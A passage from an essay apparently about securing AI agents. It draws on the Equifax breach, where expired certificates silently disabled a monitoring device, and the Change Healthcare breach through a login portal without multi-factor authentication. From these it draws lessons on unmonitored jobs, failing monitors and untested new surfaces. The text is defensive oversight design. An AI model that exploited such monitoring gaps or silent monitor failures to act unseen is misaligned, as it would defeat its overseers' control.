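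A list of certificates and their expiry dates would have exposed the problem earlier. House investigators found that Equifax had let at least 324 certificates expire, including 79 used to monitor highly critical parts of its business. Equifax could also have sent a harmless imitation of an attack through the device every week to test the whole process, including whether anyone received the alert.

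The device's failure was also easy to overlook. If it had blocked all encrypted traffic when the certificate expired, the portal would have stopped working and someone would probably have fixed it that day. Such interruptions are expensive, so a company can't set up every monitor to block activity when it fails. But for agents that can do irreversible damage, it makes sense to pause them automatically when their monitor stops working.

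### Change Healthcare: one login page

Change Healthcare processes payments and insurance claims for much of the US health system. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter one of its remote-access portals. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the portal didn't have multi-factor authentication. UnitedHealth's policy required it on systems accessible from outside the company.

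UnitedHealth had bought Change Healthcare in late 2022 and was still upgrading its older technology. A manager who knew the policy could easily have assumed that every portal complied with it. The company discovered the intrusion when the criminals launched ransomware nine days after getting in. By then the criminals had also stolen data. UnitedHealth later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people. Witty confirmed that the company had paid a $22 million ransom in bitcoin.

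Someone could have found the gap by scanning the network for every login page visible from the internet and trying to log in to each one with a test account and only a password. A list of the systems already enrolled in multi-factor authentication would have omitted the portal, because it was not enrolled. For AI agents, the equivalent is to start from the cluster's own record of who launched each job and look for jobs missing from the monitor's logs.

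The case illustrates how one unprotected login can undermine a good policy, an effect that could only be inferred from Marsh McLennan's insurance data. Multi-factor authentication on the other systems may still have stopped many thieves with stolen passwords during the same months, but failed logins rarely receive public scrutiny. A second proof of identity might not have kept these criminals out, since they could have tricked an employee into approving the login or found another way in.

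An acquisition adds surfaces that the buyer's safeguards have never covered, and so does connecting a new contractor platform to a company's agents. In either case, the company can keep the new surface disconnected until someone has tested the essential controls on it. That would have been hard for UnitedHealth, because hospitals and pharmacies relied on the acquired business every day. It would be much easier for the example company, because its new platform would have no users yet.
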